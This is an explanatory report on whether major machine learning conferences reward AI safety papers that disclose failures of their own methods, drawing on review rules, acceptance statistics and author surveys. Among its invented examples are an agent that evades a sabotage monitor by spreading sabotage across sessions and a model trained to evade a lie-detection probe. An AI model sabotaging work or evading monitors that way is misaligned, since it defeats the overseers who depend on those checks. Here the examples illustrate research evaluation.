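# Do Machine Learning Venues Reward Safety Papers That Report Their Own Method's Failures?

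## What counts as reporting a failure, and how conferences choose papers

Machine learning researchers publish most of their important work at conferences rather than in journals. The three largest general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Each meets once a year, sends submissions to anonymous reviewers and publishes the papers it accepts. A growing share of those papers concern AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or goals their makers did not intend.

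A company that relies on a filter or a monitor needs to know when it stops working, and the people who built it are often the first to find out. Those people also need reviewers to like their paper. Whether conferences reward or punish authors for reporting such failures is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because "reporting a failure" can mean at least five different things.

### Five kinds of disclosure

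To distinguish them, suppose a team builds a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags answers where the model is lying.

The mildest disclosure is a limitation statement, a passage on what the study did not test or cannot show. For example, a team might write that it tested its probe on only two models, neither of which was trained to evade it. Readers learn the limits of the evidence, but no one has yet observed the probe failing.

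The team could go further and train a model to evade the probe. That would be an adaptive evaluation, a test by someone who knows how a safety method works and tries to make it fail. Suppose the probe catches 95% of lies in ordinary use and 30% after this training. If the authors publish both numbers and still present the probe as an advance, they have reported a measured failure in an otherwise positive paper.

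Or perhaps the probe did no better than a second language model reading the transcript, and the team writes a paper whose main finding is why the probe failed.

A refutation comes from other researchers, who might show that a published lie-detection probe recognises the topics of the false statements in its training data rather than detecting lies. An impossibility result uses a proof to rule out a whole class of methods, without anyone having to build or test them. For example, a theorist might prove that no test confined to a model's answers on a fixed list of prompts can distinguish an honest model from one that gives the same answers on that list but lies elsewhere.

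These acts carry very different risks for the people who perform them. A limitation statement takes one sentence and gives a hostile reviewer no number to quote. Reporting the drop from 95% to 30% does give the reviewer a number, and it counts against the authors' own method. A rival group has the opposite incentive, because its paper is stronger the worse the probe does. Reviewers will judge the theorist on the proof. So a warm reception for attack papers or impossibility theorems is weak evidence about what happens to authors who report an own-method failure, whether as one result among several or as the main finding.

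### A definition, and where it fits safety badly

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) formally define a negative result in machine learning in *Position*, an ICML paper that calls on the field to publish more such results. They start from what they call the usual null hypothesis of empirical machine learning, that a proposed method does not show significantly better predictive performance than existing methods on a relevant subset of problems. A result is negative when the experiments give no ground for rejecting that hypothesis. They distinguish novel-method negative results, where a new method fails to beat the state of the art, from existing-method negative results, where an established method does worse than people expected. They think the field publishes the existing-method kind more readily, but they offer no count. They also acknowledge a personal stake, because reviewers had rejected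 some of their own papers for uncompetitive results.

The definition works for an image classifier but less well for safety, first because it is comparative. Suppose the best existing filter stops 40% of attacks and a new one stops 60%. The new filter is a positive result under the definition, but it still fails to keep attackers out, because an attacker who gets five independent tries will get through with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

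Many safety studies have no proposed method to compare. When evaluators test whether a model can help build a weapon and find that it cannot, the null finding is good news if the test was sensitive enough to detect the ability, and nearly useless otherwise. The phrase "could not reject the null" describes both cases. Impossibility results also fall outside the definition, because Karl and colleagues exclude theory and consider only papers that examine a method and measure its performance.

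This report defines a negative result more loosely, as a finding that an expected effect or improvement did not appear, or that a goal cannot be reached. Karl and colleagues' definition fits safety less well, even if robustness, which they mention as a secondary measure, replaces predictive performance. It refers to a "relevant subset of problems", but in safety an adversary may choose the problems, and will choose the ones on which the method does worst.

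### From submission to decision

All three conferences handle papers through OpenReview, a website where reviewers post their assessments and authors respond. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook describes the procedure for the main track, which is the most prestigious part of the conference and publishes full research papers. Authors upload an anonymous paper with at most nine pages of main text and choose a contribution type from a list that now includes Negative Results. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the organisers assign the papers.

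Each reviewer writes an assessment, rates the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Scores of 3 and 4 are both for "technically solid" papers, but a paper gets a 3 if the reasons to reject it outweigh the reasons to accept it. The handbook's example of a reason to reject is limited evaluation, which many authors admit to in their limitation statements.

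The area chair, a senior researcher in charge of a batch of papers, then reads the reviews and writes an initial meta-review telling the authors what, if anything, could change the outcome. Under NeurIPS's 2026 timetable, authors saw their reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to reply. They could not revise the paper, but they could answer each review in up to 10,000 characters and include new results. They then had a week of discussion with the reviewers and area chair, followed by another week of discussion without the authors. The area chair then wrote a final meta-review and went through the decisions with a senior area chair, and the program chairs, who run the process, settled the hard cases. Authors received the decisions on 24 September.

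Every reviewer sees a reported failure when first scoring the paper, before the authors can respond. If the authors leave the failure out, it does not hurt the paper's chances unless a reviewer asks about it, and they can then answer with new experiments.

The other two conferences, ICML and ICLR, differ in some details. For 2026, ICML allowed an author rebuttal, a reviewer follow-up and an author follow-up, each up to 5,000 characters. Its area chairs also recommend acceptance or rejection. At ICLR, senior area chairs calibrate decisions across area chairs, help decide borderline papers and take the most difficult ones to the program chairs. Author replies at ICLR have mostly affected papers already near the borderline, where a small change in score can alter the result.

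Review scores influence acceptance decisions but don't determine them. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that area chairs often won acceptance for papers that reviewers disliked, and that some highly rated papers were rejected because an area chair found a serious problem after the author reply. The chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised a score just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion. Measuring how admitted failures affect scores is therefore not enough to establish how they affect acceptance decisions, which are also partly random.

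### How many papers get in, and why it matters to authors

The NeurIPS main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, up from 9,467 submissions in 2020, and accepted 5,290 (24.5%). The chairs say venue space had a negligible effect on the 2025 decisions. ICML (2026) reports accepting 6,552 of 24,661 submissions (26.6%). In *NeurIPS 2026*, written for the cloud company Nebius, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) count 7,896 main-track papers at that year's NeurIPS, about 50% more than in 2025.

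ICLR's acceptance rate depends on which papers are counted. In its retrospective on the year's reviewing, ICLR (2026) reports 5,355 acceptances from 19,525 submissions, or 27.4%. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and the organisers removed 779 more for breaking the rules. ICLR accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision.

For a researcher, an acceptance is a credential. ICML requires its reviewers to have been a primary author of at least two papers at venues such as these three. Universities also advertise acceptances. Aarhus University called its own "a major research milestone" in *Major success at ICML 2026 with 13 accepted papers*. Karl and colleagues argue that people who must publish regularly drift towards projects with a low chance of a negative result. This is enough to explain why an author would hesitate to give reviewers a reason to reject a paper, though it doesn't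 show how much one more paper helps a job application.

### Safety papers at the three conferences

Safety used to be a negligible part of these programmes. A count completed in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and that NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety (frontier risks and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It placed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

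| Year | Safety's share of acceptances | Number of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 |

The share grew about 25-fold in seven years, with the sharpest jump between 2023 and 2024. The exact totals depend on how the model separated safety from related topics, such as explainability and work on hallucinations, and the boundary is unclear. The rise is so steep that it would probably still appear even if the model had misclassified many papers.

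The safety papers also fall into 17 subfields in this count. Interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, is the largest with 657 papers. Alignment training, which tries to make models behave as intended, has 457. Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) has 298, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) has 286. Those last two make up a quarter of the total, and researchers in both routinely make systems fail, though often the systems are other people's. Some topics that safety researchers discuss a lot hardly appear. Control, the study of how to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause some, has nine papers.

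Most of these papers come from outside the dedicated safety organisations. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with available full text had a confirmed link to a safety organisation, training programme or funder on the counters' list. For 2026, the figure was 150 out of 954. These are lower bounds, since the list is incomplete and the search covered only the front matter and acknowledgements. Even so, the typical author of a safety paper probably works under the same pressures as any other machine learning author. Evidence from machine learning in general therefore deserves some weight for safety papers, at least where no direct evidence exists.

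### Why accepted papers alone cannot answer the question

The 2,328 safety papers do not include any that the conferences rejected, so counting how many report a failure of their own method cannot show whether conferences punish or reward such reporting.

Write F for a paper that reports an own-method failure and A for acceptance. The quantity of interest is the acceptance rate of candid papers divided by the acceptance rate of the others. By Bayes' rule,

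$$\frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(A\mid \text{not }F)}=\frac{P(F\mid A)}{P(\text{not }F\mid A)}\times\frac{P(\text{not }F)}{P(F)}$$

Calculating the first factor on the right requires only the accepted papers. The second factor depends on how common candid papers were among all submissions, so calculating it also requires the rejected papers.

Accepted papers alone can't show whether a conference favours papers that report a failure, because acceptance rates also depend on how many such papers were submitted. Suppose a conference accepts 1,000 of 4,000 submissions, and 100 of the accepted papers report a failure. If 400 submissions reported one, the acceptance rate was 25% both for those papers and for the rest. If only 200 did, the rate was 50% for those papers and about 24% for the rest. If 1,000 did, the rates were 10% and 30%.

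Comparing scores among accepted papers introduces a different error. If reporting a failure lowers a paper's score by half a point, the accepted papers that report failures were good enough to get in despite the lower score. They are probably better than other accepted papers in other respects, so someone who looked only at accepted papers could conclude that reporting failures goes with quality and does no harm.

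Rejected papers are hard to find for two of the three conferences. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but makes a rejected paper public only if its authors opt in, and few do. *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, from the conference statistics site Paper Copilot, lists 5,275 accepted papers but only 251 of the roughly 16,000 that were not accepted. Those 251 are not a random sample, because their authors chose to make them public. For ICML, Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 162 rejected papers from a year with 12,107 submissions.

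ICLR is the exception. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* includes 8,452 rejected and 5,096 withdrawn papers. Records like these make it possible to compare acceptance rates directly, and ICLR has compared the rates for papers with and without an author on the program committee. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the committee, and those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of the rest. That gap doesn't prove that committee membership itself wins acceptances, since experienced authors also tend to write better papers. A raw comparison of candid and less candid papers would have the same weakness, because a team that attacks its own method may also be more careful about everything else.

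The ICLR 2026 review scores cannot be used to tell whether authors who admitted a failure persuaded their reviewers, because ICLR reset every score to its value before the author replies. In the middle of the discussion period, someone had exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large number of submissions. After reports of threats and attempted collusion, ICLR reset the scores, froze the discussion and gave each paper to a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. The organisers found that acceptances tracked reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years.

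## What the written rules say about negative results and limitations

Most of the rules on how reviewers should treat negative results and admitted weaknesses are recent. NeurIPS introduced its paper checklist in 2021 and its Negative Results category in 2026. Before that, authors learned what to emphasise mainly by reading successful papers. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analysed 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers line by line. Performance was the most frequent justification for the work, and novelty was also among the most common, so a student imitating these papers would have learned to write about performance. Only one of the 100 papers discussed how the work might do harm. Discussing harm to society is different from reporting that a method doesn't work, so the study doesn't show whether authors were hiding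 failures.

### Novelty and negative results

Authors are now asked for something broader. The current rules include those of the three general conferences and of ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which publish research on language technology. Authors submit papers to a common pool and then take the finished reviews to a particular conference.

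| Venue | Negative results | Admitted limitations |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Separate contribution type with a high bar | Reviewers should reward candour; a Limitations section is optional |
| ICML | No separate category | Reviewers should reward candour |
| ICLR | No separate category | No Limitations section among the statements it requires or recommends |
| ACL Rolling Review | Welcome on the same terms as positive results | Limitations section compulsory; reviewers should not simply list its contents as weaknesses |

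None of the four requires a paper to beat the best existing method. ICLR tells reviewers that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself a reason to reject a paper that convincingly demonstrates new and relevant knowledge. ICML and NeurIPS tell reviewers that originality doesn't require a new method, and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. NeurIPS also reminds area chairs that new approaches can't be expected to match the state of the art at first.

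Of the four venues, ACL Rolling Review most plainly invites authors to report failures of their own methods. Its call for papers gives examples of welcome negative results, including an idea that "seemed great (for well-justified reasons), but didn't work". Authors must still explain why the result is interesting and important, as they must for positive results.

ACL Rolling Review also gives reviewers a list of 16 common but poor reasons for rejecting a paper, including that its results are negative, that they don't beat the state of the art, and that they aren't surprising. The organisers reject the last reason because many findings look obvious only in retrospect, and some intuitive claims have never been tested empirically. Authors can report a reviewer who relies on one of these reasons, and the area chair can take the report into account.

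ACL Rolling Review asks reviewers to score soundness and excitement separately, and the overall recommendation draws on both. It tells reviewers that excitement reflects personal taste and needs no explicit justification. A reviewer who finds a reported failure unsurprising shouldn't call the paper unsound for that reason, but can still give it a low excitement score without explaining why.

An example in ICLR's guide shows how a reported failure can hurt a paper even when nobody demands state-of-the-art results. The guide reproduces a review from an earlier conference as a model of a good negative review. The paper under review proposed a change to a standard learning algorithm and tested it on two simple control problems and the video game Pong. The reviewer points out that the established algorithm did better on Pong, and wonders whether the new method won on the other two problems only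 because the authors had tuned the established algorithm badly. The reviewer had plenty of other complaints, including missing experimental details, and the suspicion about tuning may have been correct. But the authors gave the reviewer grounds for that suspicion by including the Pong result.

ICML's scoring scale poses a difficulty for negative results. It defines a weak accept, the lowest favourable score, as a technically solid paper whose contribution others are likely to build on. A reviewer who takes "build on" in its ordinary sense will look for a method that works, although researchers also build on failures by avoiding or explaining them.

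### Promises about honest disclosure

NeurIPS and ICML tell reviewers that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being up front about limitations, but neither has a separate score for this. On both forms, reviewers answer the limitations question with a "yes" or with suggestions for improvement, and the definitions of the overall scores don't mention candour. Reviewers can still give credit for it under quality at NeurIPS or soundness at ICML, where the conferences ask whether the authors have been honest about strengths and weaknesses.

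NeurIPS requires every submission to include a checklist of questions about research practice. In the checklist, NeurIPS acknowledges that authors may fear reviewers will treat complete honesty about a paper's limitations as grounds for rejection. It promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise such honesty, and warns that the outcome could be worse if reviewers discover a limitation the authors left out. ACL Rolling Review repeats this passage in its own checklist.

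Under the rules, reviewers should not penalize a paper for disclosing a weakness, but they can still penalize it for having one. For example, a reviewer can admire a team for reporting that its filter fails in long conversations and still score the paper lower because of that failure. The reviewer would have followed the rules, yet the team would have done better not to report the failure.

The warning about discovery is meant to change that calculation. Suppose reviewers take off one point for a failure they know about and a further half point if it was concealed, and they discover a concealed failure one time in five. Hiding the failure then lowers the score by 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points on average. Reporting it lowers the score by one point before any credit for candour, so it gives a higher expected score only if that credit is more than 0.7 points. These numbers are invented, but one in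 five may be too high for a failure that appears only in experiments left out of the paper. NeurIPS doesn't require reviewers to read supplementary material, and ACL Rolling Review tells its reviewers that they have no obligation to run code.

The NeurIPS checklist also lets authors leave limitations and failed experiments undiscussed. An author may answer "No" to the question about limitations, which NeurIPS defines to mean that the paper has limitations but does not discuss them, and this answer is generally not grounds for rejection. In another item, authors state whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for instance on failed experiments left out of the paper. Readers can therefore learn that some experiments failed without learning what failed.

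ACL Rolling Review is stricter. Since December 2023 it has required a section headed "Limitations", which doesn't count towards the page limit. Papers without one are desk-rejected, meaning the organisers turn them down without full review. Under its list of poor reasons for rejection, reviewers should not copy a paper's stated limitations into the review as weaknesses, and a reviewer who thinks a limitation invalidates the work has to argue why.

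However, ACL Rolling Review doesn't allow new methods, analysis or results in that section, and may desk-reject a paper that includes them there. The organisers want to stop authors from using it to get around the page limit. Authors can therefore use the free space to say "we did not test long conversations", but not to report a new experiment showing that the method fails in them. That experiment has to go in the main text, where it takes space from results that make the method look good, so requiring a limitations section does little to get measured failures reported.

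Karl and colleagues want conferences to encourage researchers to describe in their successful papers what didn't work along the way, but they oppose scoring papers more highly for doing so. They argue that this would be unfair to researchers with nothing of interest to report and might lead some to include "fake failures". The worry about fake failures is reasonable for stories about abandoned variants, which are easy to invent. It seems weaker for a measured failure of the final method, since inventing one would make the researchers' own contribution look worse.

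### The NeurIPS Negative Results type

NeurIPS (2026) introduced contribution types, including Negative Results for papers whose main contribution is understanding a negative result. The review form is the same for every type, but reviewers must interpret its four criteria according to the type. Nobody can change the type after submission, so authors who choose Negative Results can't switch to the General type if the reviewers are unconvinced.

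To meet the NeurIPS quality criterion, a paper with a negative result must include a deeper analysis as well as the failed experiment. The analysis can consist of informed conjectures tested by careful experiments, a rigorous proof, or a mixture of the two. The clarity criterion is the same as for any other paper.

The bar for significance is high. A negative result should change how researchers approach an important question, or show them that they should be asking it differently. A negative result about something few people would need or want does not qualify. But NeurIPS explicitly allows authors to leave the remedy to future work. This is useful for safety research, where finding a flaw and fixing it can be separate projects that require different skills.

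NeurIPS also sets a high bar for originality. The result must be surprising and should contradict a popularly held understanding. NeurIPS gives an example that fails this test: a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, cannot reproduce a curved one. A paper could prove this rigorously, explain it clearly and show that it matters a lot, but it would still fail on originality because readers already know the result or would expect it.

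A paper submitted as Negative Results must meet a higher bar for significance and originality, but it avoids a comparison that General papers face. One of the NeurIPS questions about a General paper's significance is whether it handles a difficult task better than previous work, which a paper about a failure can't claim. However, NeurIPS counts new insight into existing methods as original in a General paper, even if the insight isn't surprising.

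NeurIPS offers two older papers as models for this type of paper. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that several definitions of fairness for risk scores can't all hold at once. Zhang and colleagues showed that the accepted explanations could not account for why neural networks perform well on new data. Both papers overturned other people's ideas rather than reporting the failure of a method their own authors had invented.

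NeurIPS has gentler criteria in its Evaluations and Datasets track, which covers benchmarks, data and the study of how researchers test AI systems. NeurIPS tells reviewers for this track that negative results are valuable when rigorously supported. It also counts exposing failure modes as a form of originality, and doesn't require the result to contradict what people believed. A team that discovers its safety benchmark gives misleading scores could submit there, but a team whose new safeguard doesn't work would have to turn its paper into a study of evaluation.

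The criteria alone can't show whether reviewers treated the Negative Results label as a protection or a handicap. One could check by comparing submission and acceptance figures for each type, but neither the NeurIPS announcement nor its reviewing guidelines gives them, and both date from before the 2026 decisions.

### Three invented safety papers

Suppose a team invents a training method meant to stop a model from giving advice on weapons. The method works no better than the standard one, and the team can't say why. Under these criteria, a paper reporting this fails on quality, because its only result is an experiment that didn't turn out as hoped. It probably also fails on significance, since nobody was waiting for this method, and on originality, since nobody believed that it worked. If the paper is well written, it would still score high on clarity.

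A second team studies a language model that many companies trust as a monitor to read the transcripts of AI agents and flag sabotage. The team finds that the monitor misses sabotage when an agent spreads it over several sessions, and further experiments show that this happens because the monitor judges each session separately. The paper does well on every criterion, even if the team doesn't build a better monitor. It explains the failure, and the finding matters to people who use the monitor and contradicts what they believed.

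Outsiders would usually write a paper reporting the monitor's failure, which would make it a refutation of someone else's work. The monitor's inventors could write it too, but only after other people had come to trust the monitor, and by then the inventors would already have received credit for the original success. Under the criteria, inventors fare much better if they report a failure late than if they report it at the start.

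A paper might present a filter that stops 90% of attacks in short conversations and 35% in conversations of more than 50 turns, and report both figures. The main contribution is the filter, so the paper belongs under General. It deserves credit on quality for an honest and unusually thorough evaluation. A reviewer could rate its significance high because the filter may be the best available for short conversations, or low because it may be nearly useless, since attackers can simply keep talking. The written rules don't settle which view should win, and a reviewer who saw only the 90% figure would not have thought of the second.

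*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026), which argues for reforming image-processing research, offers a more favourable way to judge that paper. It proposes that mapping the conditions under which a method works should count as a scientific contribution in itself. By that standard, finding where the filter stops working is part of the achievement, and it would probably also be valuable to a company deciding where to use the filter.

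### Why a new method's failure rarely surprises anyone

The first team could fix some of its problems with more work. An explanation would improve the paper's quality, and a lesson that applied to other methods would improve its significance. Surprise is harder to add because it depends on what readers already believed.

In information theory, an event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, so less likely events carry more. Suppose researchers give a typical new safeguard a 10% chance of beating the standard one. Its success would carry 3.3 bits, but its failure, at 90%, carries only about 0.15. If they are 95% confident in the monitor, its failure carries 4.3 bits, nearly 30 times as much as the safeguard's. These probabilities are illustrative, but in any field where most new ideas fail, a new method's success will be more surprising than its failure, while the reverse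 will be true of a trusted method.

A new method can still produce a surprising failure if it rests on a widely shared assumption. Suppose most researchers believe that a model can't give dangerous advice on a subject missing from its training data. A team removes the subject, trains a model and finds that the model still gives such advice. The result would matter even though nobody relied on the team's safeguard, because many people relied on the idea behind it. Such a failure could meet the NeurIPS standard if the team rules out the possibility that it left some of the subject in the data.

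### Should a negative result have to be surprising?

In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, the economists Alexander Frankel and Maximilian Kasy (2022) give a formal reason to favour surprising results. They model a journal with limited space whose readers use its findings to choose a policy. In the model, a finding should be published if it changes readers' beliefs enough that the improvement in their decisions justifies the space it takes up. A result close to what readers already expected changes their beliefs too little to meet this standard.

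This fits one kind of reader of safety papers well. A company that adopts new safeguards only after someone has shown that they work won't change its plans because an unknown safeguard failed, but it might change them quickly if it learns that its current monitor misses sabotage.

Researchers use published results to decide what to try next. If five teams would otherwise spend two months each on the same unworkable idea, an early report of its failure could save up to ten months of work. Frankel and Kasy conclude that precise null results can merit publication once future studies are taken into account. They also find that standard statistical inference remains valid only if publication doesn't depend on what a study found. Karl and colleagues also worry about wasted work, and compare a field that doesn't publish its failures to a learning algorithm that receives no negative feedback.

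The premise of limited space also needs adjusting for conferences, since the NeurIPS chairs said that venue space had a negligible effect on their 2025 decisions. Reviewers' and readers' time is still scarce, though, and many reports about ideas that didn't work would use up a lot of it.

Another argument for a demanding standard is that a null result may be weak evidence that a method doesn't work, because the researchers may have chosen poor settings, tested it on the wrong problem or made a mistake in the code. Karl and colleagues reply that positive results are open to similar doubts, since a small improvement may come from lucky settings or carefully chosen datasets. They think reviewers should demand careful experiments in both cases.

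That reply is right about experimental care, but it overlooks that a team can show a method works with one fair test, whereas showing that it can't work requires ruling out all the reasonable settings the team didn't try. Five learning rates and four penalty strengths already give 20 combinations, and a team that tried three of them has weak grounds for calling the idea a failure.

For many safety claims, the burden of proof is reversed. A claim that a safeguard resists attack covers every attack, including those nobody has thought of, so a single successful attack refutes it. Poor tuning is therefore a much weaker objection to researchers who report that an attacker broke their working filter than to the first team's paper, where it is a serious objection because the training method never beat the standard one. A critic of the filter result can say at most that better settings might have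 stopped that attack, and the researchers can test this.

Karl and colleagues argue more broadly that performance is a poor measure of a paper's worth. They cite a review by Roberts and colleagues of machine learning models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course. Roberts and colleagues identified 2,212 studies, closely examined the 62 most promising and found no clinically useful model. Karl and colleagues also cite an analysis of Kaggle competitions in which some winners' gains were smaller than the noise in the evaluation. They accept that the average paper with a performance gain probably has more impact than the average paper without one. But they see performance as one informative but noisy signal, which reviewers rely on because it is easier to judge than significance or novelty.

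These examples show that useless methods can get good scores. The separate claim that reports of failed methods would be useful has less evidence behind it, and these examples don't establish it. For safety, the first point may be enough to justify some change. If reviewers can't trust a high benchmark score to mean that a safeguard works, they have a reason to value authors who looked for where it fails.

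Karl and colleagues advise reviewers to consider how surprising a new method's failure is, and see little sense in publishing a failure that was predictable and obvious. They also ask for an explanation, though less insistently than NeurIPS does. Authors who don't have one can offer an intuition and some research questions, or at least say whether the failure deserves further work.

The remaining disagreement is over failures that nobody could have predicted. Suppose informed researchers would have given a new safeguard an even chance of working. Karl and colleagues would allow a paper reporting its failure, because the failure wasn't obvious in advance. A strict reading of the NeurIPS rules would exclude the paper, because the result contradicts no popular belief. ACL Rolling Review would tell reviewers not to reject it for lack of surprise.

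The ACL wording about an idea that seemed great for well-justified reasons is probably the best of the three tests for papers that report their own method's failures. It excludes ideas that never had much chance, but it doesn't require anyone to have already relied on the method. It also fits Frankel and Kasy's reasoning if researchers count as readers, because another team is likely to try an idea with good reasons behind it.

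## How authors decide what to disclose

NeurIPS and ICML promise that reviewers won't punish candour, but the promise changes what authors write only if they believe it. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) provide the most direct evidence about those beliefs in *REAL ML*. They consulted 30 researchers while designing exercises to help people write about the limitations of their work.

### What authors fear

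Smith and colleagues first interviewed 20 machine learning researchers who had all written and reviewed papers. Each researcher brought one of their own published papers and searched it for limitations as if it had not yet been published. The team then interviewed six people who knew machine learning but specialised in fields such as psychology or research ethics. Finally, four more machine learning researchers tried the exercises on papers they were about to submit and answered a survey.

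Over half of the participants raised the fear that disclosing limitations makes rejection more likely. One disclosed only a few of the limitations they knew about, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another usually listed only three or four per paper, partly for the same reason. Two of the less experienced researchers said their advisers had told them they were listing too many, so students may learn this caution from their advisers. One participant, whose work on adversarial attacks and trustworthy AI was the closest to AI safety, had left out limitations that could matter to society because other papers didn't mention limitations of that kind.

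The researcher who worried that admitting limitations gives reviewers reasons to reject a paper also thought that reviewers reject papers for admitting too little. An author who believes both will try to list enough limitations to look candid, which does not require reporting the worst one. As a reader, though, one participant wished that other people would report their failed experiments, because it would show what not to try.

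Smith and colleagues asked researchers what they believed but did not observe how reviewers treat candid papers, which they say still needs research. The fear could be exaggerated, although the 20 researchers in the first stage had at least some experience as reviewers. Authors in other fields share this fear. Smith and colleagues quote a biomedical paper in which Milo Puhan and others write that authors believe a paper's chance of acceptance falls beyond a certain level of transparency, perhaps to zero.

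Smith and colleagues recruited their small sample largely through Twitter and personal contacts. They suspect that their volunteers were more open about limitations than most researchers. If so, the fear may be even more common among other researchers. But people who worry about disclosing limitations may also be more likely to volunteer for such a study. The interviews covered limitations of every kind, including untested languages and small datasets. Researchers are presumably more afraid to report a measured failure of their own method than any of these.

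### What authors write when a section is compulsory

Language-technology venues run by ACL now require a Limitations section, so their papers show what authors do when they have to discuss limitations. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, analysed 16,067 of these sections from papers published between 2020 and 2025 at the ACL annual meeting and EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing).

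The researchers used one language model to split each section into passages and another to label the passages from a codebook. The second model could propose new labels, which the researchers accepted, merged or rejected. They ended up with 40 kinds of limitation and ten kinds of other content, such as plans for future work. On 150 sections that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model's labels matched theirs about as closely as the researchers' labels matched one another. That check used the original codebook, so it didn't cover the label for poor performance, which came later.

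Before the mandate, fewer than 10% of papers had a Limitations section. The share jumped to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022, the first conference with the requirement, and reached 100% at EMNLP 2025. As a way of getting authors to write the section, the rule worked. The sections mostly contain mild admissions:

| What authors admitted | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The study left something out, such as larger models or other languages | 62.9% |
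| The method has constraints built into its design | 39.8% |
| The method needs a lot of computing power | 20.5% |
| The method fails, or may fail, in new settings | 15.0% |
| The method did worse than a comparison, or barely better | 7.1% |
| An improvement on one measure made another worse | 3.4% |

Scope limitations, the first kind in the table, appeared in about 30% of sections in 2020 and over 65% in 2025. The fastest-growing type was a statement that the authors had tested only models of a certain size. The average number of different limitations per section also rose, from fewer than two to about three, but authors wrote less about each one. The median section in 2025 was only 139 words long.

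The 7.1% doesn't measure how often authors are honest about failures. Thaeprasit and colleagues studied only accepted papers, most of which probably present methods that did well. They also looked only at the Limitations section, but an honest author might put a bad result in the main text, where ACL Rolling Review requires new results to go. The label also covers methods that fell short of human experts or a theoretical maximum, which few readers would call failures.

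Authors also tended to place admissions of poor performance next to strong results or plans for future work. Thaeprasit and colleagues compared the order of the passages in each section with random shuffles of the same passages. A statement of strong results came immediately before an admission 23.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% in the shuffled versions. Plans for future work also followed admissions more often than expected by chance. Thaeprasit and colleagues call the first habit a "preemptive buffer" and the second a "soft landing", but they acknowledge that the order of passages can't reveal intent. Authors may put strong results first simply to make a comparison clear. For example, an author who reports that a filter does badly in long conversations needs to mention how well it does in short ones.

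It is harder to defend a Limitations section that doesn't explicitly state any limitations. In 2025, 90 papers had a Limitations section in which the model found no explicit limitation. When the researchers read these sections, they found that some only implied a limitation by proposing future work. For example, an author might write that extending the method to long conversations "remains an area for future exploration" without saying that nobody had tested it on them.

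Thaeprasit and colleagues decline to say that the mandate caused the shift towards scope limitations, because large language models were spreading through the field at the same time, and many researchers could not afford to test the biggest ones. The comparison with earlier years is also unreliable. Their yearly figures imply fewer than 80 sections in 2020 and about 6,300 in 2025. The early sections were also voluntary, and researchers who choose to write one probably have something more specific to say than those who are required to.

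### A model of the decision

Authors risk little by admitting a scope limitation, such as testing only two models, partly because reviewers can see it anyway. The NeurIPS warning that reviewers may discover unacknowledged limitations is a weaker reason to disclose a failure in an experiment that the paper leaves out.

To see how much less, it helps to work with chances of acceptance instead of review scores. Suppose the authors know about a failure and care only about getting the paper accepted. If they hide it, reviewers discover it with probability *d*. The paper's chance of acceptance is *a* if reviewers don't discover the failure and *b* if they do. If the authors disclose the failure themselves, the chance is *c*. Disclosure pays when

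$$c > (1-d)\,a + d\,b$$

Take some illustrative numbers, with *a* = 0.35, *b* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.2. Hiding the failure gives a chance of 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.29, so disclosure pays only if candid papers get in more than 29% of the time. If reviewers accept only 25% of candid papers, authors do better by hiding the failure unless the risk of discovery is higher. Rearranging the inequality gives the break-even point:

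$$d > \frac{a-c}{a-b} = \frac{0.35-0.25}{0.35-0.05} = \frac{1}{3}$$

For a scope limitation, *d* is close to 1, so authors gain almost nothing by omitting it. For a trivial failure, *c* is close to *a*, so authors lose little by reporting it. The model predicts that authors will conceal a failure when it is serious and only they have the evidence. The Limitations sections fit this pattern, with many admissions about scope and few about performance, but they would also look like this if most accepted methods performed well.

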